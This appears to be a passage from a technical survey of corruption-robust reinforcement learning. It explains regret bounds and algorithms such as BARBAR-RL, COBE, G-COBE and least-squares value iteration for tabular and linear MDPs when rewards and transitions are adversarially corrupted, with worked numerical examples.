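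The number of rollouts depends on the number of state-action pairs, so ESTALL needs fewer rollouts than there are policies when there are many policies. For each pair, take the highest expected number of visits per episode among the policies rolled out so far. With high probability, a new policy fails too often at the pair only if it visits the pair more than twice as often as this maximum, or if it is the first to visit it at least ε/(SAH) times per episode. Rolling out the new policy therefore at least doubles the maximum or raises it to ε/(SAH). Since the maximum can't exceed H, each pair causes at most about log₂(H²SA/ε) rollouts. For the MDP with 10^60 policies and ε = 0.1, this bound is 16.3 for each of 20 pairs, or about 326 policies in all.

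F is very large. For the eight policies of the three-state example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 2.7 million, whereas averaging about 1,150 real trajectories per policy would be accurate enough. Most of the excess is needed for ESTALL to reliably count visits to pairs that a policy reaches very rarely. Wang and colleagues' original method needed a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε³, because it used each batch of data to simulate only one trajectory per policy. Sharing the lists among all F trajectories reduced this to 1/ε².

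### What a finished or unfinished run reveals

When ESTALL finishes, its estimate for every policy is, with high probability, within

7ε + (H·C_tr + C_rew)/F

of the policy's value in the nominal MDP, where C_tr and C_rew count only the corruption during ESTALL's own rollouts. Random error accounts for ε. Failed simulations account for 6ε, since at most 6εF/H of the trajectories fail and each loses at most H. The last part is small because a false entry can affect at most one of the F trajectories of any policy. The factor H is there because a false next state can change the rest of that trajectory.

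The limit on the number of rollouts holds only if C_tr is at most εF/(2SAH²). An adversary with a larger budget can divert rollouts away from a state, so that the state's lists stay short and one policy after another fails there. If ESTALL still needs more episodes after using its planned number, C_tr has very probably exceeded that threshold. Because F is proportional to 1/ε², the threshold is proportional to 1/ε, and so roughly to the square root of the number of episodes.

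False rewards can't make a simulation fail, because failure depends only on which pairs the simulation visits. A finished run is much weaker evidence than an unfinished one, because the adversary may have falsified transitions without making any list too short.

### Random scheduling and restarts in BARBAR-RL

BARBAR-RL combines the two algorithms. It starts with all the policies in one group, and each epoch then has four steps:

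1. Sort the policies into groups by estimated gap, so that group j contains those with gaps of about 2^{−j}.
2. Start a separate copy of ESTALL for each group, with target accuracy 2^{−j}/128 and a planned number of episodes n_j proportional to 4^j.
3. In each of the N = Σ n_j episodes, pick group j with probability n_j/N and run the policy that its copy needs to roll out next. If that copy has already finished, run a random policy from the group.
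4. If every copy has finished, compute new gaps and go on to the next epoch. Otherwise discard the epoch's data and repeat it with the same groups.

With five groups of policies, for gaps from 1/2 down to 1/32, the group with the smallest gaps gets 75% of the episodes and the group with the largest gets 0.3%. The corruption divides in the same proportions on average, so it biases every group's estimates about equally, as in BARBAR. But the number of groups is logarithmic in K, so BARBAR's factor A becomes a logarithm here rather than the number of policies.

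Without corruption, a policy in group j loses about 2^{−j} per episode, and the group gets on the order of 4^j episodes. The group's regret in the epoch is therefore of order 2^j, or about the square root of its number of episodes. When there is a clear best policy, every other policy is in a group with 2^j below a multiple of 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two best policies.

Against a pre-action adversary, the regret of BARBAR-RL is with high probability at most of order

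S²A^{3/2}H² · min{√H, √(SA)} · min{√K, 1/Δ} + S²A²H²·C_tr + SA·C_rew + C_tr²/H + C_tr·C_rew/H²,

up to logarithms. The learner doesn't need to know C_tr, C_rew or Δ. The factor min{√H, √(SA)} comes from the logarithm of the number of policies.

### Why only transition corruption enters as a square

False rewards can make a bad policy look good, and the learner then plays it too often in the next epoch, after which it has new estimates. For the same reason as in BARBAR, the excess regret over the whole run is proportional to the corruption that caused it, which gives the term SA·C_rew. Transition corruption causes a similar loss through bad estimates, multiplied by H.

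Restarts add more regret. A copy of ESTALL goes unfinished only if C_tr during that attempt is at least of order √N. If the groups are accurate, the wasted attempt adds about √N regret, which is at most a constant multiple of the corruption used to cause it. Most of the linear term in C_tr comes from these restarts.

The squared term appears when the adversary combines the two attacks. It first corrupts an epoch while letting every copy of ESTALL finish, so that the learner puts bad policies into the groups that it plays most. In the next epoch, it corrupts transitions to force restarts. The learner can't correct the groups until an attempt finishes, so it suffers the same excess loss each time it repeats the epoch. Multiplying the excess loss per attempt, of order SA(H·C_tr + C_rew), by the number of restarts, of order C_tr/(H²SA), gives a total of order C_tr²/H + C_tr·C_rew/H².

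C_rew appears only in the first factor, so the bound has no C_rew² term. If the adversary corrupts only rewards, the bound reduces to √K + C_rew, with the factors above.

The table gives the corruption terms for the three-state example, with constants and logarithms omitted.

| Total budget | All on rewards | All on transitions | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 19,400 | 9,375 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 644,000 | 262,500 |
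| 10,000 | 60,000 | 51,440,000 | 19,500,000 |

The total reward over a million episodes is at most 2,000,000, so the last two entries in the bottom row are vacuous. At a budget of 100, most of the difference between rewards and transitions comes from the linear coefficients, which are 6 for rewards and 144 for transitions. At a budget of 1,000, the squared term is the larger part of the entry in the transition column.

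Chen and colleagues take the theorem to suggest that corrupted transitions affect regret much more than corrupted rewards do. An upper bound can't establish that, and Wei and colleagues later removed the squared term for the same kind of adversary, which shows that it came from the algorithm rather than the problem itself.

If 100 of a million episodes are completely rewritten, BARBAR-RL's full bound is about 166,000 on this count, compared with 4.1 million for SUPERVISED.C. The smaller figure is not a usable guarantee either, because with the constants that Chen and colleagues specify, BARBAR-RL's first epoch in the three-state example would last more than 400 trillion episodes. A run of a million episodes would end during that first epoch.

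### Elimination against a post-action adversary

With five groups, a post-action adversary could wait for the group that gets 0.3% of the episodes and use its whole corruption budget there. The bias in that group's estimates would then be about 341 times larger than under random scheduling.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm for this case, BRUTEPOLICYELIMINATION-RL, has only one group. Each epoch runs a single copy of ESTALL on all the remaining policies and then permanently removes those whose estimated values are too far below the best one. The required difference is wide enough to cover a total corruption of

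B = H²√(SA·K·ln M)

within a single epoch. As long as C_rew + H·C_tr is at most B, the algorithm never removes the best policy in its set. If a copy of ESTALL doesn't finish, the algorithm repeats the epoch, as before. The regret is at most of order

S²A^{3/2}H² · min{√H, √(SA)} · √K + C_rew²/(SAH³) + SAH·C_tr².

The wide margin explains the first two terms. A policy that survives an epoch of N episodes can be worse than the best by about B/N, apart from random error, so playing such policies for a comparable number of episodes adds about B to the regret. Summed over a logarithmic number of epochs, this regret is of order √K. If the corruption exceeds B, the proof uses the trivial bound HK, which in that case is smaller than (C_rew + H·C_tr)²/(H³SA·ln M).

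Reward corruption therefore adds nothing to the bound until it reaches B, when the guarantee becomes vacuous. However, the bound grows as √K even with clean data and a clear best policy, so the 1/Δ version is no longer available.

The C_tr² term comes from the restarts. The published version of the proof bounds the number of episodes in an unfinished attempt by the order of the square of the attempt's transition corruption, and the analysis assumes that the learner loses the maximum of H in each one.

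If the learner doesn't know the budget and also wants √K regret on clean data, this adversary can force some regret that grows with the square of the budget. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) proves this for bandits with two actions. Suppose a learner guarantees regret of at most 400 over 10,000 clean rounds. If action X gives a reward of 0.5 and action Y gives 0.1, the learner can take Y at most 1,000 times. Now suppose Y really gives 0.9, but the adversary lowers the reward to 0.1 whenever the learner takes Y. The learner sees the same data, so it still takes X at least 9,000 times, and its regret is at least 9,000 × 0.4 = 3,600. The adversary uses at most 1,000 × 0.8 = 800 of corruption, twice the regret guarantee.

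In general, an adversary with a budget of order √K can force regret of order K on any learner whose clean regret is √K, so the corruption term must be at least about C² at that budget. If the learner randomises, a pre-action adversary would have to lower Y's reward in every round when the learner might take it, which could require total corruption of up to 8,000 here.

When the learner knows C, the corruption term in the regret of Bogunovic and colleagues' algorithm is linear in C, up to a logarithmic factor. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) leaves open whether a learner that doesn't know C can achieve regret of order K^α + C^{1/α} for some α between 1/2 and 1. Such a learner would have higher regret on clean data but tolerate more corruption. The lower bound for bandits also applies to reward corruption in MDPs. Chen and colleagues conjecture that a term quadratic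 in the total corruption is unavoidable in their setting too.

### Running time

ESTALL needs few real episodes because F grows only logarithmically with the number of policies. But its running time is proportional to the number of policies, since it simulates every policy F times, including those it never rolls out. BARBAR-RL also stores a gap estimate for each policy. With 10^60 policies, no computer could finish the first pass, although one round of value iteration on the same MDP takes about 4,000 multiplications.

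Chen and colleagues shorten the list of policies when episodes are very long. Following Wang and colleagues, they consider all MDPs whose probabilities and rewards are multiples of a small number, and keep one optimal policy for each. Every MDP is close to one of these, so the list contains a nearly optimal policy, and using it adds at most 8H²S to the total regret. The list has at most (HK + 1)^{S²A + SA} policies. With ten states, two actions and a million episodes, this bound is smaller than the size of the full list only if H is above about 640, and it is still extremely large.

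Efficient methods for estimating all policies at once exist for clean data. They keep a running estimate of the error in each value and always explore where that error is largest, so they don't have to list the policies. Chen and colleagues considered using one in place of ESTALL, but could only bound its error under corruption by terms of order √C_tr·ε and C_tr²ε². In BARBAR-RL, the first term would turn √K into √(C_tr·K), so the corruption would again multiply the main term.

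## Testing guesses of the corruption level against one another

A learner that knows the corruption budget C can achieve regret of order √K + C with a widened bonus. When C is unknown, Wei and colleagues' method finds a good value for it during the run. The method uses several copies of the same base learner, where copy i assumes that C is at most 2^i, and discards a guess when the copies' rewards are inconsistent with it. This was the first method for tabular MDPs to achieve this regret without knowing C. It is also efficient because it doesn't need to list the policies.

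### Regret balancing

This is a model selection problem. A controlling algorithm has several base learners, each reliable under a different assumption, and should do nearly as well as the best of them without knowing which is best. Wei and colleagues adapt regret balancing, which *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (2020) analyses. Each base learner comes with a claimed bound on its regret after n rounds. The controller runs whichever learner currently has the lowest claimed regret, which keeps the claimed regrets nearly equal. If one learner has a bound of √n and another has 10√n, the second gets about one round for every hundred that the first gets. The learners whose bounds are true then each add about the same amount of regret.

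The controller can detect a false regret bound from the rewards. It adds the regret that a learner's bound allows to the reward the learner has earned, and eliminates the learner if the resulting average is still clearly below another learner's.

This controller picks learners by a fixed rule, so an adversary can predict which learner runs next and use its whole budget on that one, and every learner would have to tolerate all of C. Wei and colleagues instead pick the learner at random. As with the subsampled layers, a learner that runs with probability α_i faces only about α_i·C of a pre-action adversary's corruption on average.

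### The test in BASIC

The building block is BASIC, short for "base algorithms run simultaneously with misspecification check". It takes a lowest guess k and runs copies of the base algorithm for guesses k, k + 1 and so on, up to a guess that no adversary could exceed. Before each episode, it draws copy i with probability α_i. That copy chooses the policy for the whole episode, and only that copy learns from the result.

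Copy i assumes that C is at most 2^i, but it needs to tolerate only its own share of this. BASIC sets its tolerance to

θ_i = 1.25 α_i 2^i + 21 c_max·ι, with ι = ln(K/δ),

where c_max is the largest possible corruption in one episode, 2H by Wei and colleagues' count. The extra quarter and the second term cover the chance that copy i runs in more than its share of the corrupted episodes.

Let Y_i be the total reward that copy i has collected in the first t episodes, and N_i the number of episodes it ran. As before, Wei and colleagues scale rewards so that an episode pays at most 1. Dividing Y_i by α_i estimates what the copy would have earned if it had run all t episodes. Let R(n, θ) be the base learner's regret bound for n episodes with tolerance θ. After every episode, BASIC compares each pair of copies i < j and stops if

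Y_i/α_i + R(N_i, θ_i)/α_i < Y_j/α_j − 8(√(tι/α_j) + (ι + θ_j)/α_j).

Let Y⋆ be the total reward that the best policy would have earned in all t episodes. If the corruption so far is at most 2^i, then copy i has very probably encountered no more than θ_i of it, and its regret bound holds. The left side is then at least Y⋆, apart from chance errors that the factor 8 absorbs. The right side is at most Y⋆, because copy j can beat the best policy only through luck or false rewards, and the subtracted terms cover both. So if the test fails because the left side is smaller than the right, then with high probability the corruption has exceeded 2^i, and therefore also 2^k, the lowest guess.

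A failed test doesn't identify the corrupted episodes or show that copy j's guess is large enough. Passing doesn't show that a copy's guess is large enough, because a copy whose guess is far too low will still pass if it earns enough reward. In that case, the wrong guess has done little harm.

### COBE

COBE ("corruption-robustness through balancing and elimination") turns BASIC into a complete algorithm. It starts with a lowest guess 2^k of about √K and sets

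α_i = 2^{k−i−1} for i > k,

with the remaining probability, slightly more than 1/2, going to copy k. Whenever a test fails, COBE discards the lowest guess, increases k by 1 and starts BASIC again with new copies. (The proof would allow it to discard every guess up to i, but it doesn't need to.)

For K = 1,000,000, √K is 1,000 and the first power of two above it is 2^10 = 1,024, so COBE starts at k = 10 if we ignore the factors of S, A and H. Copy 12 uses the guess that C is at most 4,096. It runs with probability 2^{10−12−1} = 1/8, so it has to tolerate corruption of about 4,096/8 = 512. The table shows several copies and the corruption each would be exposed to on average if C were 3,000.

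| Copy | Guess 2^i | Probability | Share of the guess, α_i 2^i | Corruption met when C = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/2 | 512 | 1,500 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 1/4 | 512 | 750 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1/8 | 512 | 375 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 1/16 | 512 | 188 |
| 22 | 4,194,304 | 1/8,192 | 512 | 0.4 |

The fourth column is constant because each doubling of the guess halves the probability. Every copy therefore has about the same allowance for corruption. COBE balances regret this way, so no copy's regret bound is much larger than copy 10's. Copies 10 and 11 receive more corruption than their share of the guess, and copies 12 and above receive less.

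The exact tolerances are larger, about 2,052 each, because they include the term 21 c_max·ι, which is about 1,412 when H = 2 and δ = 0.05. In a run of this length, this allowance for bad luck is more than twice the allowance for the expected corruption.

The constants also make the test insensitive. Suppose false data have led copies 10 and 11 to go right from *start* in the three-state example, while copy 12 plays the best policy. On the scale used here, going right earns 0.30 per episode and the best policy earns 0.46. After a million episodes, the scaled-up totals for copies 10 and 12 differ by about 160,000, but the terms subtracted on the right side of the test come to about 225,000, so copy 10 passes. In a run of a hundred million episodes, COBE would start at k = 14. The corresponding difference would be 16 million and the subtracted terms about 1.8 million, so the misled copy would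 fail the test well before the end.

### Deriving √K + C

Let i⋆ be the first copy whose guess is at least C, and suppose that it isn't the lowest copy. Copy i⋆ and the copies above it have correct regret bounds, so each loses at most R(N_i, θ_i). A lower copy may have a false bound, but it has passed every test before the last episode, so its scaled-up reward can't be far below that of copy i⋆. Multiplying that limit by α_i gives the copy's actual loss. Since the α_i add up to 1, the total regret of one run of BASIC is at most of order

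Σ_i R(N_i, θ_i) + √(K/α_{i⋆}) + R(N_{i⋆}, θ_{i⋆})/α_{i⋆}.

Now take R(n, θ) = √n + θ, which is the form of the tabular base learner's bound without the factors of S, A and H and the logarithms. The three parts are then easy to bound:

- Each R(N_i, θ_i) is at most about √K + 2^k, and the number of copies is only logarithmic in K.
- Copy i⋆ runs in about α_{i⋆}K episodes and tolerates about α_{i⋆}2^{i⋆}. Dividing its regret bound by α_{i⋆} gives √(K/α_{i⋆}) + 2^{i⋆}, and 2^{i⋆} is less than 2C because i⋆ is the first adequate guess.
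- Since 1/α_{i⋆} = 2·2^{i⋆}/2^k and 2^k is at least √K, the term √(K/α_{i⋆}) is at most √(4C√K), which is at most √K + C.

With K = 1,000,000 and C = 3,000, √(K/α_{12}) is about 2,800. If COBE started from a guess of 1 instead of 1,024, copy 12 would run in only one episode out of 8,192, and this term would be about 90,500. In general, the term would be of order √(CK), so the high starting guess keeps a factor of √C from multiplying √K. The high guess does not worsen the worst-case bound, because a tolerance of √K adds only about √K to the regret.

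Finally, a test can't fail (except with small probability) once the lowest guess is at least C. COBE therefore restarts at most about log₂ K times, and each run adds at most order √K + C. The full tabular bound, up to powers of H and logarithms, is

√(SAK) + S²A + SA·C.

This bound grows with K and C at the same rate as the known-budget bound of Wu and colleagues, and that rate is the best possible. Schlisselberg and colleagues still cited this bound in 2026 as the result for regret on the nominal MDP. COBE also takes little compute, since each episode needs at most one value iteration, for the copy that runs.

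In SUPERVISED.C, one factor of C_ep came from how rarely the first tolerant layer takes control, and the other from that layer's wide bonuses. COBE's first adequate copy runs much more often, in about a √K/C share of episodes. It also allows only for its own share of the corruption, so dividing by α_{i⋆} gives 2^{i⋆} rather than its square. The factor for trajectory mismatch also disappears. Each copy controls whole episodes and the test uses only their total reward, so no copy has to learn what to do in states another copy reached.

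BARBAR-RL's C_tr² term came from restarts, whose number could grow with C_tr. COBE can restart only a logarithmic number of times because each restart doubles the lowest guess.

The table compares the bounds for K = 1,000,000, keeping only K and C. The total reward available is 1,000,000.

| C | Lykouris and colleagues, (1 + C)√K + C² | Chen and colleagues, √K + C² | Wei and colleagues, √K + C |
|---|---|---|---|
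| 100 | 111,000 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 2,001,000 | 1,001,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 110,001,000 | 100,001,000 | 11,000 |

Algorithms for environments that change over time can also handle corruption. Wei and colleagues give the bound for one of them as √K + C^{1/3}K^{2/3}, which is about 216,000 in the last row. This is almost twenty times as large as √K + C, though it isn't vacuous. Including S and A would raise all the figures. For the three-state example, COBE's bound in the last row rises from 11,000 to about 62,000.

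### Finding the best policy first

COBE's bound is of order √K even if there is no corruption and one policy is clearly the best. Giving it base learners with gap-dependent bounds doesn't change this, because the test compares scaled-up totals, which have chance errors of order √t, and a copy can lose that much reward without failing it.

Such base learners do settle on the best policy sooner, though, and Wei and colleagues use this in a second algorithm, G-COBE. It starts from a small guess 2^k that doesn't grow with √K and repeats two phases:

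1. Run BASIC for L episodes, where L is of order 4^k, with at least half of the probability on copy k. If a test fails, increase k by 1 and start again. Otherwise take the policy that copy k ran most often as the candidate for the best policy.
2. Run a procedure called TwoModelSelect, which divides the episodes between the candidate and a learner that may use any policy except the candidate. If it stops early, increase k by 1 and return to phase 1.

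If L would exceed K, G-COBE switches to COBE for the remaining episodes.

The candidate is correct with high probability once 2^k is well above 1/Δ + C, where Δ is the difference in value between the best and second-best policies. Copy k's regret is then at most of order 2^k. Each episode with a wrong policy loses at least Δ, so copy k runs wrong policies in at most order 2^k/Δ episodes. It runs far more episodes than that in total, at least about 4^k/2. In the proof, wrong policies account for at most 3 units of episodes out of at least 11, where a unit is 2^k/Δ times a factor for the base learner, so copy k runs the best policy in a clear majority of its episodes.

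TwoModelSelect needs a learner that can choose any policy except the candidate. The base learner works with actions and has no list of policies from which to remove the candidate, so Wei and colleagues add a first step in which the learner chooses one of S copies of the MDP, one for each state. In the copy for state s, the learner may not take the candidate's action in s. This rules out the candidate in every copy, but any other policy differs from it in at least one state and is available in that state's copy. If the candidate in the three-state example goes left everywhere, the best remaining policy is in the copy for *poor*. It goes right in that state and has value 0.90 on the original scale, compared with 0.92 for the candidate. COBE is the learner on this larger MDP, and it can share data among the copies because an action has the same consequences in all of them.

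### Adjusting the gap estimate

If the gap Δ were known, the learner would need to try the alternatives only about 1/Δ² times to confirm that the candidate was better. Because Δ is unknown, TwoModelSelect uses an estimate g, which starts at about 1/√L. It runs in epochs. In an epoch of at most M episodes, it uses the alternative learner with probability 1/(2Mg²) and the candidate otherwise (again omitting constants and factors of S, A and H). If an epoch ends without a change to g, the next one can last up to 2M + 1/g² episodes.

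For example, if L = 10,000, then g = 0.01 and the first epoch has 10,000 episodes.

| Epoch | Length | Probability of using the alternatives | Episodes with the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1/2 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 30,000 | 1/6 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 70,000 | 1/14 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 150,000 | 1/30 | 5,000 |

The epochs get longer but the amount of exploration in each stays the same, so the total exploration grows only logarithmically.

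During each epoch, TwoModelSelect compares the candidate's reward with that of the alternatives, again dividing by the probabilities. If the candidate leads by clearly less than g/2 per episode, g is too high, so TwoModelSelect divides it by 1.25 and begins a new epoch. If the lead exceeds 3Mg plus a multiple of √L, g is too low, so TwoModelSelect multiplies it by 1.25, which reduces the exploration. The algorithm stops if g falls below its starting value or if the number of epochs exceeds 3 log² K.

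If the candidate is wrong, the best policy is among the alternatives, so the candidate can't outperform them for long. A single reduction of the estimate from its starting value ends the procedure, and the regret up to then is of order √L + C. If the candidate is right and 2^k is large enough, the true gap exceeds g throughout. The estimate rises only while it is below 40% of the true gap and never falls, so TwoModelSelect runs until the last episode.

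In all, each value of k adds regret of order √L + C, and √L doubles as k increases by 1. The increases stop once √L is of order 1/Δ + C. With all the factors except powers of H and logarithms, G-COBE's regret is

min{S²A/Δ, √(S²AK)} + S²A + SA·C,

or min{1/Δ, √K} + C in short. The √K term is larger than COBE's by a factor of √S.

The gap-dependent bound takes effect only in very long runs. With Wei and colleagues' constants, L must exceed a hundred trillion episodes before the theorem guarantees (up to the failure probability) that G-COBE finds the best policy of the three-state example. It may well find the policy much earlier.

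A later paper, *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (2023), gives a simpler reduction for bandits. It also uses a candidate, but gives it to a single base algorithm as input and then monitors how often that algorithm chooses each action. Few base algorithms meet the conditions for this reduction, so the paper adds a second one that makes the approach more general.

### What the policy gap leaves out

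G-COBE requires a unique best policy. If two policies are equally good, one of them is always among the alternatives, so Δ is zero and only the √K bound remains. This requirement is restrictive because policies can also tie when they differ only in states that the best policy never reaches. For example, if going left from *start* always leads to *good*, the action in *poor* has no effect on the value of going left, so two policies have the highest value and Δ = 0. Chen and colleagues ignore ties by defining the gap as the smallest positive difference from the best value, which would be 0.4 here on the original scale.

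Even without ties, 1/Δ can be much larger than GapComplexity, as in the earlier example where the learner rarely reaches *poor*. GapComplexity, by contrast, is at most SA/Δ, up to factors of H. According to Chen and colleagues, the two measures are close when the best policy is likely to reach a state where it differs from the second-best. The weaker measure, 1/Δ, suits G-COBE because the method compares total rewards, which hardly change after a mistake in a rarely visited state. Wei and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can achieve min{GapComplexity, √K} + C without knowing C.

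Two later results use the gaps between actions, but under stronger assumptions. Jin and colleagues proved in 2023 that nominal regret can be of order

min{U, √K} + C_rew + C_tr,

where U depends on the gaps between actions and is no larger than the measure in Wei and colleagues' bound. Their algorithm must know C_tr, though not C_rew. They couldn't remove this requirement with a reduction like COBE, because the reduction itself adds √K. Li and colleagues also have a gap-dependent bound, but only for corrupted rewards. If the learner sees the rewards of all state-action pairs after each episode, their U is H²X²A log²K/gap_min, where X is the number of states counted over all steps.

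G-COBE also requires every episode to begin in the same state or in a state drawn from a fixed distribution, and any departure from that distribution counts as corruption. Under COBE, an adversary may choose the starting states without using any of its corruption budget.

### Sharing data and the price of not knowing C

COBE wastes data. Copy 12 learns from only one episode in eight, and whenever a test fails, COBE discards what all the copies have learned. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) avoids this waste in bandit problems where actions consume limited resources. Its algorithm, Shared-Grid, also uses guesses of zero and successive powers of two, but all the guesses share one data set and one set of estimates. They differ only in the width of their confidence intervals and the actions they recommend, and a master algorithm combines the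 recommendations into one set of action probabilities. Because the shared data contain all the corruption, the method loses the advantage of a tolerance of α_i 2^i. An MDP version would also have to handle trajectory mismatch, which COBE avoids by keeping the copies separate.

Not knowing C increases COBE's regret bound by only logarithmic factors. Some increase of this kind may be unavoidable in problems where those factors matter. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) studies a seller who sets a price in each round. It proves that a seller who doesn't know C can't achieve a certain regret bound with probability 1 − 1/K for every C, even if the adversary fixes all its attacks in advance. The bound would imply regret below order log² K on clean data. A seller with such low regret rarely tries prices above the one that looks best, so some stretch of rounds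 contains hardly any of these trials. The proof builds a corrupted problem around that stretch, in which the seller's regret exceeds the bound.

### Adversaries that act after the draw

The random draw protects COBE only if the adversary fixes the episode's corruption before the draw. In the example with C = 3,000, a post-action adversary could corrupt only the episodes where it recognises copy 12's policy. Copy 12 would then receive all 3,000 units of corruption instead of about 375, and 3,000 exceeds its tolerance of 2,052. The adversary could also distort the test. Copy 12's total is multiplied by 8, so each false unit of reward raises it by 8 and could make a good copy look inadequate.

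*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) explains that, because of this requirement, COBE doesn't directly extend the paper's guarantee against a post-action adversary to an unknown C. COBE's bound must also use the larger, pre-action budget. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) has a pre-action adversary, so it can run G-COBE in each epoch to handle unknown corruption.

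A better test would not solve the problem. Bogunovic and colleagues' lower bound for two actions showed that a post-action adversary can exploit any learner with low regret on clean data. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) extended this result to linear bandits with d-dimensional actions. If a learner that doesn't know C has regret of at most R on all clean problems, an adversary with a budget of order R/d can force regret proportional to K. The best possible R is of order d√K, so a budget of order √K is enough. A learner with a fixed guess of √K has regret of order d√K when the corruption is at most √K, and no useful guarantee above that. No learner with near-optimal regret on clean data can do better against a post-action adversary, so testing several guesses has no advantage over using a single fixed one.

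## Linear models: why least squares fails and how weighting repairs it

In a tabular MDP, a false observation affects only the average for the state-action pair where it occurred. When there are too many states for a table, the learner has to share data between states, so a false observation in one state distorts the estimates for others. Data is usually shared through linear least squares, but a wider bonus then no longer keeps the extra regret from corruption additive, and the learner has to change the regression itself.

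### Linear MDPs and least-squares value iteration

A linear MDP describes each state-action pair by a known vector of d features, φ(s, a), whose length is at most 1. Rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in the features:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ and p(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′).

The learner knows φ but not the vectors θ and μ(s′). For any guess V about the values of next states,

r(s, a) + Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = φ(s, a)·(θ + Σ_{s′} μ(s′) V(s′)).

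The Bellman update therefore always produces a linear function of the features, so the learner estimates only d numbers for each step, even with infinitely many states. A tabular MDP is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature, so d = SA. The three-state example has d = 6.

Least-squares value iteration estimates those d numbers by regression. It works backwards from the last step, like UCBVI. At step h, it gives each past observation i the target y_i = r_i + V̄_{h+1}(s′_i), which is the observed reward plus the optimistic value of the observed next state. It then finds the vector v that minimises

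Σ_i (y_i − φ_i·v)² + λ|v|²,

where the ridge parameter λ keeps v small while data are scarce. The solution is

v = Λ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i y_i, with Λ = λI + Σ_i φ_i φ_iᵀ,

and the optimistic value is Q̄_h(s, a) = min{H, φ(s, a)·v + b(s, a)}.

On clean data, the bonus b is proportional to the uncertainty u(s, a) = √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ = φ(s, a). The uncertainty u is large when earlier observations provide little information about the direction of φ. In the tabular case, Λ is diagonal and u is 1/√(N + λ), so the bonus has the same form as UCBVI's.

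The clean bonus also includes a factor of d because, as in the tabular case, the error bound has to hold for every value function the algorithm might produce. Each of these functions depends on a d × d matrix through its bonus, so the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different functions is of order d². The bonus grows with the square root of this logarithm. Since the uncertainties add up to about √(dK), the regret on clean data is of order d^{3/2}√K, up to powers of H and logarithms.

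### A wider bonus for linear MDPs

For a known budget of c corrupted episodes, Lykouris and colleagues use the bonus

b(s, a) = min{H, βdH u(s, a) + 4H²c |Λ⁻¹φ(s, a)|},

where β is a logarithmic factor. The derivation of the second term follows the tabular one. At most cH observations are false, and each can change its target by about H. A change of H in target i moves the prediction at φ by H·φᵀΛ⁻¹φ_i, which is at most H|Λ⁻¹φ| because φ_i has length at most 1. In a tabular MDP |Λ⁻¹φ| is 1/(N + λ), so this term is the familiar cH²/N, apart from the constant.

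The difference appears when the bonuses are added up. In a table the terms 1/N sum to a logarithm. For linear features the best general bound on the sum of |Λ⁻¹φ| is of order √(dK), and the regret becomes

d^{3/2}√K + c√(dK),

again up to powers of H and logarithms. The budget now multiplies √K.

Small features can make the sum of |Λ⁻¹φ| over observations large. Suppose d = 1, λ = 1 and every feature has size ε. After n observations, |Λ⁻¹φ| is ε/(1 + nε²), and the sum over K observations is about ln(1 + Kε²)/ε. With K = 1,000,000, the sum is 14 for ε = 1, 462 for ε = 0.01 and 693 for ε = 0.001. An observation of size 1 can shift the estimated parameter a lot, and it takes many observations of size 0.001 to shift it back.

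When the budget is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run SUPERVISED.C with linear bonuses and obtain regret of order

C_ep √((d³ + dA)K) + C_ep² √(dK).

The bound depends on the number of actions A because the layers pass down active sets, and each of the 2^A possible sets gives different value functions. The bound becomes vacuous once C_ep reaches about K^{1/4}, or about 32 episodes out of a million. A single learner with the fixed guess c = K^{1/4} tolerates the same amount of corruption, but its bound is of order K^{3/4} even on clean data, whereas SUPERVISED.C keeps a bound of order √K when corruption is constant.

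### A hundred false rounds in one dimension

Wei and colleagues prove with a one-dimensional example that a better analysis of the same algorithm could not make the corruption term additive. The example is a contextual bandit, which is a linear MDP with one step per episode (H = 1). Each episode's starting state determines which actions are available.

An action is a number x, and its true reward is xθ, with θ = 1 and no noise. The learner chooses between −1 and 1 in each of the first C rounds, and between −ε and ε in every later round. The positive action is always better. But during the first C rounds the adversary generates the rewards with θ = −1, so the learner observes a reward of 1 when it chooses −1. This changes each of those rewards by 2, for a total of 2C.

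After n later rounds, the least-squares estimate is

θ̂ = (−C + nε²)/(λ + C + nε²).

The least-squares estimate stays negative until n exceeds C/ε². With C = 100, ε = 0.01 and K = 1,000,000, each false observation adds −1 to the numerator and each true one adds 0.0001, so it takes a million true observations to offset a hundred false ones. The learner therefore chooses the negative action throughout the run. It loses 2 in each of the first 100 rounds and 0.02 in each of the other 999,900, or about 20,200 in total.

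Widening the confidence set does not help. An optimistic learner considers all parameters within some distance ρ of θ̂ and scores each action x by the best of them, which gives xθ̂ + ρ|x|. The actions ε and −ε get the same bonus because they have the same size, so the learner chooses between them by the sign of θ̂ alone. This is true for every ρ, even one chosen with full knowledge of C. A wide enough set contains the true parameter, so the learner's scores are optimistic as the theory requires, but it still chooses the wrong action every time.

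More exploration would not help either, because in this example the reward of −ε is just as informative about θ as the reward of ε. By the end of the run, the learner has 999,900 observations that agree exactly with θ = 1, but θ̂ is still about zero.

The most damaging size the adversary can choose is ε = 0.01. With ε = 0.1, the estimate recovers after 10,000 later rounds, and the total regret is about 2,200. With ε = 0.001, the estimate does not recover within the run, but each mistake adds only 0.002 to the regret, so the total is also about 2,200. In general, the most damaging size is √(C/K), which makes the regret of order √(CK).

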